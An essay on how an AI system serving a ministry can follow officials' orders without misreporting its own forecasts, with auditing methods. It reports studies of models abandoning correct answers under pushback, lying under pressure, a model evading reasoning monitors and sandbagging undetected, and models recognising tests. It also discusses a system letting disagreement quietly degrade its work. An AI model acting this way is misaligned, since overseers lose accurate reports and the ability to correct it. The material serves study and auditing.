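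| Draft the ministry's statement on the rule | "The ministry puts the chance of failure at 0.30" | Attribution |
| Tell the auditor that your own estimate is 0.30 | "My estimate is 0.63" | Belief, so the system cannot do as ordered |

### Using a figure without believing it

Accepting a claim means using it as a premise for some task, whether or not one believes it. The philosophers Michael Bratman and L. J. Cohen developed the idea around 1990. A defence lawyer can accept for professional purposes that her client is innocent while thinking him guilty. In Bratman's example, someone budgeting for building work assumes the cost will be at the top of the contractor's range, because running out of money halfway through would be disastrous. If a friend offered him a bet on the final bill, he would assume a lower figure, even though his belief about the bill would be the same.

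Raz also distinguished accepting a proposition from believing it. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021), he says that the only belief involved in accepting a proposition P is the belief "that it is justified to act as if P".

A system can follow an order to use the government's economic growth figure without believing that figure. Suppose the finance ministry assumes growth of 2.5 per cent next year and the system expects 1.5. A benefit would cost 980 million on the ministry's figure and 1,000 million on the system's. The system can honestly put 980 million in the budget as long as the budget states the growth assumption. The government also has a good reason to give this order, because departments' budgets couldn't be added up meaningfully if each department used its own growth forecast.

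Someone can also believe a claim without accepting it. Placani summarises a case of Bratman's in which someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but won't take this for granted until she has checked, because so much depends on it. The system might believe that a claimant's two income records probably refer to different people, and still decline to act on this until a caseworker has looked at them. Whether a system is willing to assume something is therefore poor evidence of whether it believes it.

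Placani uses the distinction between accepting and believing against Raz. She argues that his test for authority shows only that a subject would do better by treating an official's orders as binding. That gives the subject a reason to accept that the official has authority, but Raz also requires subjects to be able to form a reliable belief that the official has it. A defender could reply that having authority is simply passing the test, so there is nothing further to believe. The system doesn't need to settle this dispute if it records whether it has confirmed the deputy minister's power to give an order or only assumed it.

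### How an assumption turns into a forecast

Cohen pointed out that someone who accepts a set of premises is committed to accepting whatever follows from them. If the system only assumed a premise, it has also only assumed any conclusion that depends on it. This is easy to forget once the conclusion appears in another document.

Suppose the rule will wrongly stop 1,200 payments if it fails and 200 if it works. At a 0.30 chance of failure, the ministry should expect 0.30 × 1,200 + 0.70 × 200 = 500 wrongful stops. At 0.63, it should expect about 830. If one caseworker can handle 50 appeals a year, the appeals office needs 10 caseworkers for 500 wrongful stops and 17 for 830. The deputy minister orders the system to plan for a 0.30 chance of failure, and it writes that on this assumption the office needs 10.

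A manager copies the number into a staffing plan, which states that the ministry expects 500 wrongful stops. A briefing for the minister then cites the plan as the system's forecast. Each writer has dropped only a few words. A year later, the ministry considers the same rule for pensions, and the system searches its files for evidence. It finds the deputy minister's original opinion, the staffing plan and the briefing, which all appear to agree.

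If the system counts these as three independent opinions rather than one, its credence that such a rule will fail drops to 0.24 instead of 0.63, and it recommends going ahead. Its belief has changed without any official telling it to, because it obeyed a proper order to assume something and later mistook its own obedience for evidence.

Every assumed figure should be labeled with the name of the person who chose it and the date, and every figure calculated from it should have the same label. Where the choice materially affects a decision, as between 10 caseworkers and 17, the system should give both results. The label is safer in the same sentence as the number ("500 on the deputy minister's assumption") than in a footnote, because people copy the number without the footnote. It should also be in the data file, where the next program to use the figure will find it. Labels will still get lost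 when someone retypes a number from a printed page, so a system that finds a forecast under its own name should check how it produced that forecast before relying on it.

### Speaking for the ministry

Governments need people to write in their name. A speechwriter does not lie by drafting a speech she disagrees with, because the audience takes the speech as the minister's. Similarly, if the deputy minister asks for a press release, the system can write that the ministry expects the rule to work, because this accurately reports the ministry's position.

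Some orders concern only vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that, for now, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of the old one. A system that drafts an agency's letters can follow this order whatever it thinks of the name. If a reader asks it whether today's models are more intelligent than people, the order doesn't supply the answer.

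Attribution makes a statement honest only if it is accurate about who thinks what. "The ministry expects the rule to work" is true if the people who speak for the ministry do expect it. "The ministry's analysis shows that the rule will work" is false if the only analysis is the system's and it shows the opposite. It would also be false to write in a press release that nobody warned of errors. Attributing that claim to the minister would not make it honest, because whether anyone warned her is a matter of fact and the warning is on file. The ministry can leave the system's forecast out of a press release, since readers know that ministries argue for their own policies, but it cannot leave the forecast out of an answer to a court that has asked for all of them.

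An AI system must also make clear whose view it is giving. Claimants who ask the ministry's chatbot whether their payments are at risk may think they are hearing the system's own assessment. If the chatbot replies "the risk is low", that should be its own assessment. If the ministry wants the chatbot to give the ministry's position instead, the chatbot can say "the ministry's view is that the risk is low", and claimants can then ask what that view is based on.

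### Reporting an estimate under orders

When an auditor asks the system "what is your estimate?", the true answer is 0.63, because the question is about the system's own view. Neither acceptance nor attribution would make 0.30 a true answer. Lowering its estimate to 0.30 would make that answer true, but it would be sycophancy. The system therefore has to decline an order to answer 0.30, even if it would carry out every other order from the same official. Testers can measure whether models decline such orders under pressure.

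An order to report something false differs from an order to apply a bad rule, which leaves the system's warning on record. A false report removes the warning, and the people it deceives are often those who could have reversed the official's decision. This difference holds even though applying the rule may do far more harm to claimants than one wrong number in a file. Refusing the order also doesn't seem to block any legitimate purpose, since she can already overrule the forecast, publish her own estimate with reasons, and have the budget drawn up on it.

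She might object that "estimate" in her ministry means the official figure. The system can then write "the official estimate is 0.30". She might also have a good reason to keep the forecast confidential, for example because it would show dishonest claimants which records the ministry can't match. An order to say nothing is an order about conduct, and the system can follow it by telling a journalist that it isn't allowed to discuss its estimates, but it must not say that it has none. An auditor who is entitled to the figure should still get it, through the channel the ministry set up for objections.

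Many tasks combine a judgement with a rule for making it. Suppose the deputy minister thinks the system is too lenient and tells it to find more claimants "probably fraudulent". If it puts that label on people it believes are honest, it makes a false report about each of them. But she can order it to flag every claimant whose two records differ by more than 10 per cent, and the system can apply that test to everyone, because "flagged under the 10 per cent test" is true of each file it marks. An official who is entitled to set the standard can nearly always get what she needs this way, though she cannot order the system to say that the people it flagged are frauds.

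### Hurricane Dorian

On the morning of 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump tweeted that several states, including Alabama, would probably be hit harder than expected. About twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would not be affected. The forecasters were responding to worried residents, and the service's director said afterwards that they learned only later where the alarm had come from. The storm stayed well to the east, and Alabama was unharmed.

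On 6 September, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, issued an unsigned statement. It said NOAA's information had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could affect Alabama, and that the Birmingham tweet had used absolute terms inconsistent with the probabilities in the best forecasts at the time.

Each of these claims has some support, because forecasts had given part of Alabama a small chance of such winds. But together they would naturally lead a reader to conclude, falsely, that the agency's scientists now thought the president had been right and Birmingham wrong.

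Two inquiries reported in 2020. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, which oversees NOAA, traced the statement to a White House request for a correction or an explanation. Her office found that department officials had led a flawed drafting process that didn't involve NOAA enough, and that they had unnecessarily rebuked forecasters for doing their jobs. She warned that the statement could damage public trust in the agency's science. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, which NOAA had asked to investigate, found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and a senior communications official had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy.

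The Commerce Secretary could have said in his own name that he thought the tweet too absolute. That would have been a fair point, and people could have judged it as a politician's opinion of a forecast. Issuing the statement in NOAA's name gave it the credibility of the forecasters it criticised. People in the path of a storm have to decide whether to leave their homes, so they need to know that a forecast is what the forecasters think.

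The case also shows that checking each sentence for truth is not enough. An AI system ordered to "clarify" its 0.63 forecast could write that the forecast was uncertain, that other views existed and that the rule might well succeed. All three statements would be true, but a reader would think the system had withdrawn its warning. Its designers need to test what readers conclude as well as what the system writes.

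### Deference in American courts

American judges have had to work out what they are reporting when they defer to an agency's reading of the law. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court treated an agency's opinion as experienced advice that could persuade courts but not control them. The opinion's weight depended on how thorough and well reasoned it was and whether the agency had been consistent. This is theoretical authority, and a careful AI system would treat an official's forecast much the same way.

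*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) went further. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency had decided that a whole plant could count as one source. The Supreme Court held that if Congress had not clearly settled the point, a court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the court would not have chosen. In *Brand X* (2005), a case about broadband, the Court added that an agency's reasonable reading could displace a court's earlier one, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

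A judge who applied *Chevron* could rule for an agency without pretending to agree with its reading of the statute. She had to decide whether that reading was permissible, not whether it was the best one, so she could write that she would have read the statute differently but that the agency won because its reading was reasonable.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use independent judgement about what a statute means. They may still give an agency's view the respect described in *Skidmore*. If the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, the court must recognise this and ensure that the agency stays within the limits of that choice. Justice Kagan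 dissented, arguing that many gaps in statutes raise questions of policy or science that Congress would rather leave to an agency's experts than to a court.

The contrast is useful for a designer, even though the majority based its decision on the text of a statute about who decides, and nobody had accused judges of dishonesty under *Chevron*. If the deputy minister asks the system whether her reading of "verify" is reasonable, it can say yes and add that it would read the word more narrowly. If she asks what "verify" means, it has to give its own reading, giving weight to her experience as far as that is persuasive. She can choose which question to ask, but she shouldn't be able to ask the first and present the answer as a reply to the second. The comparison is limited because a court's reading binds the parties, while the system's is an opinion that the ministry's lawyers can reject.

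### What the US government requires of the models it buys

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or conflicting. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

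On its face, the first principle protects the system's forecast, because a model that answered a factual question with a minister's number instead of its own estimate would not be truthful. The exception in the second principle resembles attribution, since it allows a slant that the user asked for or can see.

Vought (2025) set out the budget office's guidance on how vendors should show compliance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He told agencies to obtain at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For more assurance, agencies can ask how training affected factual accuracy, what the standing instructions tell the model to do when evidence conflicts, and how the model scored on tests for bias, such as paired prompts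 on political topics. The guidance says agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. It also says they should make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance lapses after two years unless his office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

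The wording then changed several times in 2026. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that named DEI as an ideological dogma. In June, it removed the reference and added a requirement to give a vendor written notice, and the basis for the finding, before making the vendor pay the costs of a terminated contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft still required a model to be truthful and neutral. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

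The final clause took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it replaced the detailed duties with a single one. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must still acknowledge uncertainty. This is weaker than a duty to be truthful, though perhaps more realistic for a technology that makes mistakes. The president's order still applies to agencies, and the Pentagon has kept closer to it. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes October 2026 guidance that keeps both principles, makes compliance mandatory and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

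The GSA clause could also help with labelling assumptions. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that reasons or retrieves documents in several steps must give the government a summary of the steps it records, including an audit trail. An auditor could use the summary to trace the 500 wrongful stops back to the deputy minister's assumption. But the clause covers only the steps a system records, and MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to mark which premises someone told the system to assume.

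### Could the rules be used to dictate answers?

There is a good case for such rules. A few companies supply models to many agencies, so any slant a developer builds in will affect many decisions, and no voter chose the developer. The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other groups. It says that the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI products but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. It also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions and test results, which is much less intrusive than prescribing answers. A government with different politics could want the same protection from developers whose politics it opposes.

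The order is difficult to apply because someone has to decide which answers are ideological. It counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Researchers study both, and a vendor might worry that an accurate summary of the research would be held against it. A defender of the order could point out that a model asked about these concepts has been prompted to discuss them. But that defence is weaker when an official asks a general question about hiring and the model mentions bias because the evidence is relevant.

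The final GSA clause reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that ideological content could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor. But he considers it better balanced than the earlier drafts, and he welcomes the power to suspend because AI tools can behave unexpectedly.

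An official who wanted a particular answer would not have to order it. If the ministry had bought its system under such a contract, it could send the vendor a notice claiming that the forecast of 0.80 showed hostility to the government's welfare policy. The vendor could defend the forecast and risk losing the contract, or adjust the model to be more optimistic about government policies in general. After that adjustment, the system would sincerely report 0.30 the next time, and an honesty test that compared its statements with its beliefs would find nothing wrong. The clause requires vendors to report changes that make a model materially less truthful, but they report them to the government, which would not help if the government had asked for the change.

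Published standards would make this harder. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government ones. In the ministry's case, a fair test would check whether the system's forecasts came true equally often for different governments' policies. A vendor could answer a complaint with those results, and an official who still objected would have to explain what was wrong with them.

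The American rules also put the duty of truthfulness on the seller. Neither the president's order nor the budget office's guidance forbids officials from telling a model what figure to report, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. NOAA's scientific integrity policy, by contrast, applied to the agency's own managers, so investigators could find in 2020 that its acting head had violated it. A ministry that wants honest estimates from its AI system needs a similar rule for its officials. The deputy minister may then reject a forecast and order staff to work from another figure, but may not order the system to report her figure as its own.

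## Testing whether belief and obedience stay separate

A ministry can forbid its officials to dictate an estimate, but the rule achieves little if the system adopts whatever estimate an official seems to want. Researchers have tested parts of the separation between belief and obedience by objecting to models' correct answers to see whether the models give them up, offering models reasons to lie, and asking a model for its opinion after making it argue for one side. The results are mixed, and none of these experiments reproduces a government order, so a ministry would also have to test its own system.

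### Sycophancy under pushback

In the usual experiment, a tester asks a model a question, objects to the answer and records whether the model changes it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. They attributed this partly to training, because people who rated answers, and the models trained to predict those ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In a study by Laban and colleagues, described in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), simply asking "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. Like an order given without reasons, that question provides very little evidence about the matter in dispute.

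Some of those changes may have been improvements. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the length of the reply makes a large difference. When a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones look like a single tendency to change answers, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When it has room to reason, they behave as separate tendencies, and correction becomes the larger effect. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If pushback makes it abandon 5 per cent of its right answers and correct 30 per cent of its wrong ones, it loses 4 right answers and gains 6. A benchmark that counted only the losses would make the pushback look harmful. At the same rates, a model that started with 90 right would lose 4 or 5 and gain only 3.

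Testing is harder because a user's opinion can be evidence, so some movement towards it is reasonable. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, after a named third party had predicted the outcome, and after the user had. The difference between the last two shows how much extra weight a model gives an opinion just because it is the user's. In log odds, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.15 towards the user's opinion in total, GPT-4o-mini 0.40, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B 1.16. Shifts of those sizes would lower the ministry system's estimate from 0.80 to about 0.77, 0.73 and 0.56. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift also appeared when the opinion was a third party's, whereas Llama's appeared only when it was the user's.

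These models were small or inexpensive, and they had to predict how conversations would end and judge whether actions were moral or socially acceptable. Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy sometimes reduced a model's error. If a model had adjusted its estimate too little in response to the evidence, the user's opinion could accidentally push the estimate closer to the right figure. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might therefore give a sycophantic system a better score.

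Training a model to resist opinions could, if done crudely, leave the ministry with a system that resists the evidence in the deputy minister's pilot study as firmly as it resists her order. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats separating factual sycophancy from useful updating as an open problem. It also warns that "sycophancy" covers several distinct behaviours, so a system that keeps its forecast under pressure might still overpraise her draft legislation.

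A model that changes its answer after an objection may still encode the original one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. To see which heads produced the change, the researchers copied the activity of individual heads from before an objection into the model's processing after it. Several of the heads involved still strongly encoded the original correct answer, apparently as part of suppressing it. If this happens in other models, some apparent changes of belief are only changes in what the model reports.

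A system can also keep its view but express it so gently that nobody notices. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, in several languages, models responding to false claims surround their disagreement with affirming phrases. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, the structure and phrasing of a model's pushback were related to how well it corrected people's beliefs. A deputy minister who reads that her rule "has real strengths, though some payments may stop" could easily miss that the system's forecast is 0.80, which is a good reason to require a number.

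Developers report different sycophancy trends in newer models. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, the reported sycophancy rate rose from 0.07 in xAI's Grok 4 to 0.19 in one version of Grok 4.1. Each company chose its own tests, so these results are more useful for tracking each company's progress than for deciding which model a ministry should buy.

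### Lying under pressure

Models may also misreport a view they still hold. *The MASK Benchmark* tests for this with 1,500 examples in which a false answer would serve some purpose, such as producing a favourable press statement. Another model identifies the answers given under neutral and pressuring prompts, and a program counts a contradiction between them as a lie. Evasive replies do not count as lies, nor do cases in which the model had no consistent view. The prompts avoid phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change what the model believes.

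Among ten leading models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most honest of the ten, in 26.6 per cent. Across a larger group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. A ministry should therefore not assume that a more accurate model will report its forecasts more honestly. The scoring is imperfect, since it agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 checks. But when the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth, its answers matched the scoring 83.6 per cent of the time.

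Some of the situations resemble the ministry's more than others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, including one in which a model privately receives certain facts in its standing instructions, which encourage it to tell the user something else. An official could create the same situation by telling the system to withhold 0.63 and give claimants a lower figure. Other prompts have the model draft text for someone else to publish, and a few of these might be legitimate ghostwriting.

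Scores have since risen a long way for some models. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4 per cent of cases, equalling the best earlier Claude models. Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor, with lie rates of 0.49 and 0.46 for its two versions against 0.43 for Grok 4, according to The Decoder. Yet xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training the model to be honest reduces deception. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that, for a later model, the company had a language model judge behaviour during training and lowered the reward when it found deception or sycophancy. xAI then tested honesty on a modified version of MASK. A good score after such training may partly reflect practice on similar situations, and scores from a modified test can't be reliably compared with older ones.

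Developers can also intervene more directly to make a model honest. In the original experiments, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger gain from adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6 per cent to as much as 81.2 per cent. The improvement was smaller for questions about statistics, the category closest to an order to report 0.30.

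### The GPT-4o essays

Carrying out an order may change what a model says it thinks. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four seven-point scales. Before the ratings, they told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. The first experiment had 150 runs, and in a third of them GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution instead, as a control. Compared with these controls, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations and a hostile one lowered them by 1.8.

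The second experiment, with 900 runs, is closer to the ministry's problem because it compared orders with apparent choices. Half of the prompts told the model which essay to write. The others said the model could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

| Essay | Shift when ordered (standard deviations) | Shift when given an apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +2.0 | +2.7 |
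| Hostile | −1.4 | −1.8 |

Lehr and colleagues were testing a psychological theory that someone who writes an essay because her boss demanded it can attribute the essay to the order and keep her own opinion. GPT-4o shifted less under orders than under apparent choice, but it still shifted a great deal. The theory is disputed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large replication of a 1983 experiment. In the original experiment, students who felt free to refuse changed their views more than students who felt forced.

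Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that a language model's output depends on all the text in its context, whoever wrote it. They reran the first experiment three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some runs and the user supplying it in others. The ratings followed the essay in both cases, so the model need not have written an essay to be influenced by it. This result doesn't directly explain why apparent choice made the shift larger, though Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt can have large effects. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that new data undermine the criticism, and that they never claimed their results showed sentience.

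Under either explanation, a ministry should not have the system draft a press release for a rule and then forecast the rule's results in the same session. The finding may not carry over, because GPT-4o is an old model and an opinion of a politician differs from a probability that can be checked against outcomes. The effect may also be smaller when a system sorts payments by a rule, since that work involves much less persuasive writing than an essay does. An auditor can check by asking the system for its estimate again after it has sorted the payments.

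### How training for obedience could change forecasts

A new session removes the influence of earlier text but does not undo training. The same numerical weights produce a model's decisions and its forecasts, so training it to be more obedient may also change its forecasts.

Suppose a developer gives a model the same practice order 100 times and rewards it only for complying. Each time, the model writes a forecast before it acts. In 20 attempts the forecast is optimistic, and the model always complies. In the other 80 it is pessimistic, and the model complies half the time. Of the 60 rewarded attempts, 20 contain an optimistic forecast. If the developer then trains the model to imitate its rewarded attempts, the share of optimistic forecasts will rise from 20 per cent to 33. Two more rounds at the same rates of compliance would raise it to 50 and then 67 per cent, although nobody rewarded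 optimism and the order was no better than before.

This drift occurs only if the model's compliance is correlated with its forecasts. If it complied equally often after favorable and unfavorable forecasts, the rewarded attempts would contain the same mix of forecasts as the rest, and rewarding them would not shift its forecasts. A system that already ignores an order's merits when deciding whether to comply is therefore fairly safe to train this way. The danger is greater for a system that complies only when it agrees, which is the one that most needs the training. A developer can help counter the drift by also rewarding accurate forecasts on the same orders, using past rules whose results are known.

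There is evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model's estimates respond to opinions. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities consistent with its own earlier figures. After training, the extra shift caused by an opinion being the user's rather than a third party's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift caused by a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift caused by the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. Measuring only the extra shift would have made the problem look nearly solved. The training aimed for consistency, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding obedience would do. Sharma's finding about human raters shows how a reward meant for good answers can favour agreement.

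To check for this damage, a ministry needs the model's forecasts from both before and after the obedience training, because auditing only the finished system could miss it.

### What visible reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor may not be able to rely on it to learn the system's view. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge the model's behaviour from its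 reasoning.

OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which the testers told the model to hide, and it found no sign that the model concealed messages inside innocent-looking text. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

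The system's written reasoning can still reveal a fault, for example if the ministry's system writes that the deputy minister wants a low number and that it will therefore answer 0.30. Reasoning with nothing incriminating in it is much weaker evidence that there is no fault. The system may also have a proper reason to leave its forecast out, because the ministry may have told it not to weigh the forecast again once an order is settled. And if the reasoning includes 0.80 at one point and 0.65 at another, the auditor can't tell which figure, if either, is the system's settled view. The better method is to change one thing at a time, such as whether there is an order, and see how the answer changes, if at all.

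### Auditing the estimate

The ministry can run its audit on a copy of the system so that the test doesn't stop any real payments. The auditor gives the copy the files on the income-matching rule and asks, "What is your own estimate of the chance that this rule will fail?" In a second session, the auditor provides the same files along with the deputy minister's order, which gives no reasons, and asks the same question. In a third, the copy applies the rule to 500 cases before answering. The sessions must be separate because a system that could see its earlier answer of 0.80 might repeat it just to be consistent.

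Under the earlier assumptions about when she gives orders, a bare order justifies lowering the estimate from 0.80 to 0.78, so a drop to 0.62 is 0.16 too large. The system learns nothing new from applying the rule as long as the auditor hides the results, so the estimate should stay at 0.78.

The system's forecast for the appeals office provides a further check. At 1,200 wrongful stops for a failed rule and 200 for a working one, a chance of failure of *p* implies a forecast of 200 + 1,000*p*. Some systems would give themselves away here:

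| The system | Asked neutrally | After a bare order | After applying the rule | Wrongful stops forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps belief and obedience separate | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 980 |
| Changes its view to suit the official | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 820 |
| Keeps its view but misreports it | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 980 |
| Changes its view after doing the work | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 820 |
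| Became too optimistic in training | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 720 |

A reading of 0.62 after the order may be justified if the system assumes that the ministry tests its rules carefully, because an order would then be strong evidence that the rule is sound. Atwell and colleagues' method suggests asking the system, in a separate session, how likely the deputy minister would be to give this order if the rule were sound, and how likely if it were unsound. If it answers 0.9 and 0.8, those figures imply a reading of 0.78, not 0.62. To justify 0.62, the second figure would have to be about 0.37, and the ministry's records can show whether officials are that careful. The auditor should also try an irrelevant order, such as one to use new letterhead. If the estimate falls just as far after that, the problem is that any extra text makes the system's answers unstable, rather than that the system defers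 to orders.

When the estimate falls only after the work, the auditor should first check whether the system received any results. If few of the 500 claimants complained, a lower estimate might be reasonable. If the system received no results, the auditor can ask again in a new session with no record of the work. A return to 0.78 suggests that the text of the first session caused the change, as Cummins and colleagues would expect. If the system carries notes between sessions, the auditor may need to remove them first.

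An auditor can't tell from the size of a forecasting error whether obedience training made the model too optimistic or the model simply forecasts badly. Comparing its forecasts with those it made before the training can show which. The opposite fault is a system that gives an estimate of 0.80 whatever the files contain, and so appears steady. The auditor can detect this by changing the evidence, for example by adding a good pilot study, which should lower the estimate substantially.

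The auditor must also decide how many answers to collect. If a system's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.10, an excess of 0.16 is about one standard error of the difference with one answer per condition, and about 11 with 100 answers per condition. Confirming that the system makes the small, justified move from 0.80 to 0.78 takes more answers, since even with 400 per condition the difference is less than three standard errors. Auditors should collect these answers by asking the question repeatedly. Atwell and colleagues also tried asking models how often they would give a certain answer if asked ten times, which produced the least consistent probabilities of the methods they compared. The audit also has to cover many orders, because thousands of answers about income matching would reveal little about how the system behaves when an official orders it to change housing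 payments.

### Auditing the work

A system might report its disagreement honestly and still let it affect how well it carries out orders. To test for this, the auditor compares orders that the system's neutral forecast favours with orders that it opposes. Suppose there are 400 of each, and the system completes 96 per cent of the first group correctly and 88 per cent of the second. The standard error of the difference is

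√(0.96 × 0.04/400 + 0.88 × 0.12/400) ≈ 0.019,

so the gap of 0.08 is about four standard errors. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, and it suggests that disagreement is leaking into the work.

The most likely alternative explanation is that bad orders are harder to carry out. A rule that the system expects to fail may be vague or depend on poor records, and experienced clerks might struggle with it too. If clerks completed 95 per cent of the orders the system favours and 94 per cent of those it expects to fail, difficulty would account for only about one point of the eight-point gap. A stronger test gives the system the same order twice, with the same records, instructions and deadline, and changes only the background evidence, so that the system favours the rule in one version and opposes it in the other. If the gap remains, task difficulty cannot explain it.

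Some unfinished work is also legitimate, such as holding back the file of the claimant with the ventilator or asking a lawyer about a doubtful order. An auditor who counted those pauses as failures would penalise the system for following its instructions. The auditor should classify each failure without knowing which group it came from, and should also record whether it wrongly stopped a payment or wrongly continued one. Random errors would include both kinds. If nearly all the errors on orders the system opposes keep claimants' payments going, the system may be carrying out its own policy.

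The figure of four standard errors holds only if the 400 orders in each group are independent. If they came from only ten policies, with 40 orders under each, success on one order would help to predict success on others under the same policy. With a correlation of just 0.1 within each policy, the gap would be slightly less than two standard errors. A ministry may also have too few real orders to test. If it gave 1,000 orders a year and the system opposed 200 of them, collecting 400 real examples of opposed orders would take two years. The ministry would have to rely partly on invented orders, which a capable system may recognise as tests.

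### When the system recognises a test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says the model is "often able to distinguish evaluations from real-world deployment", even when it does not mention this. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on a later model's card, reports that the model mentioned possible tests more often than its recent predecessors, although another measure suggested the opposite. Evaluators therefore cannot reliably tell from what a model writes whether it has recognised a test.

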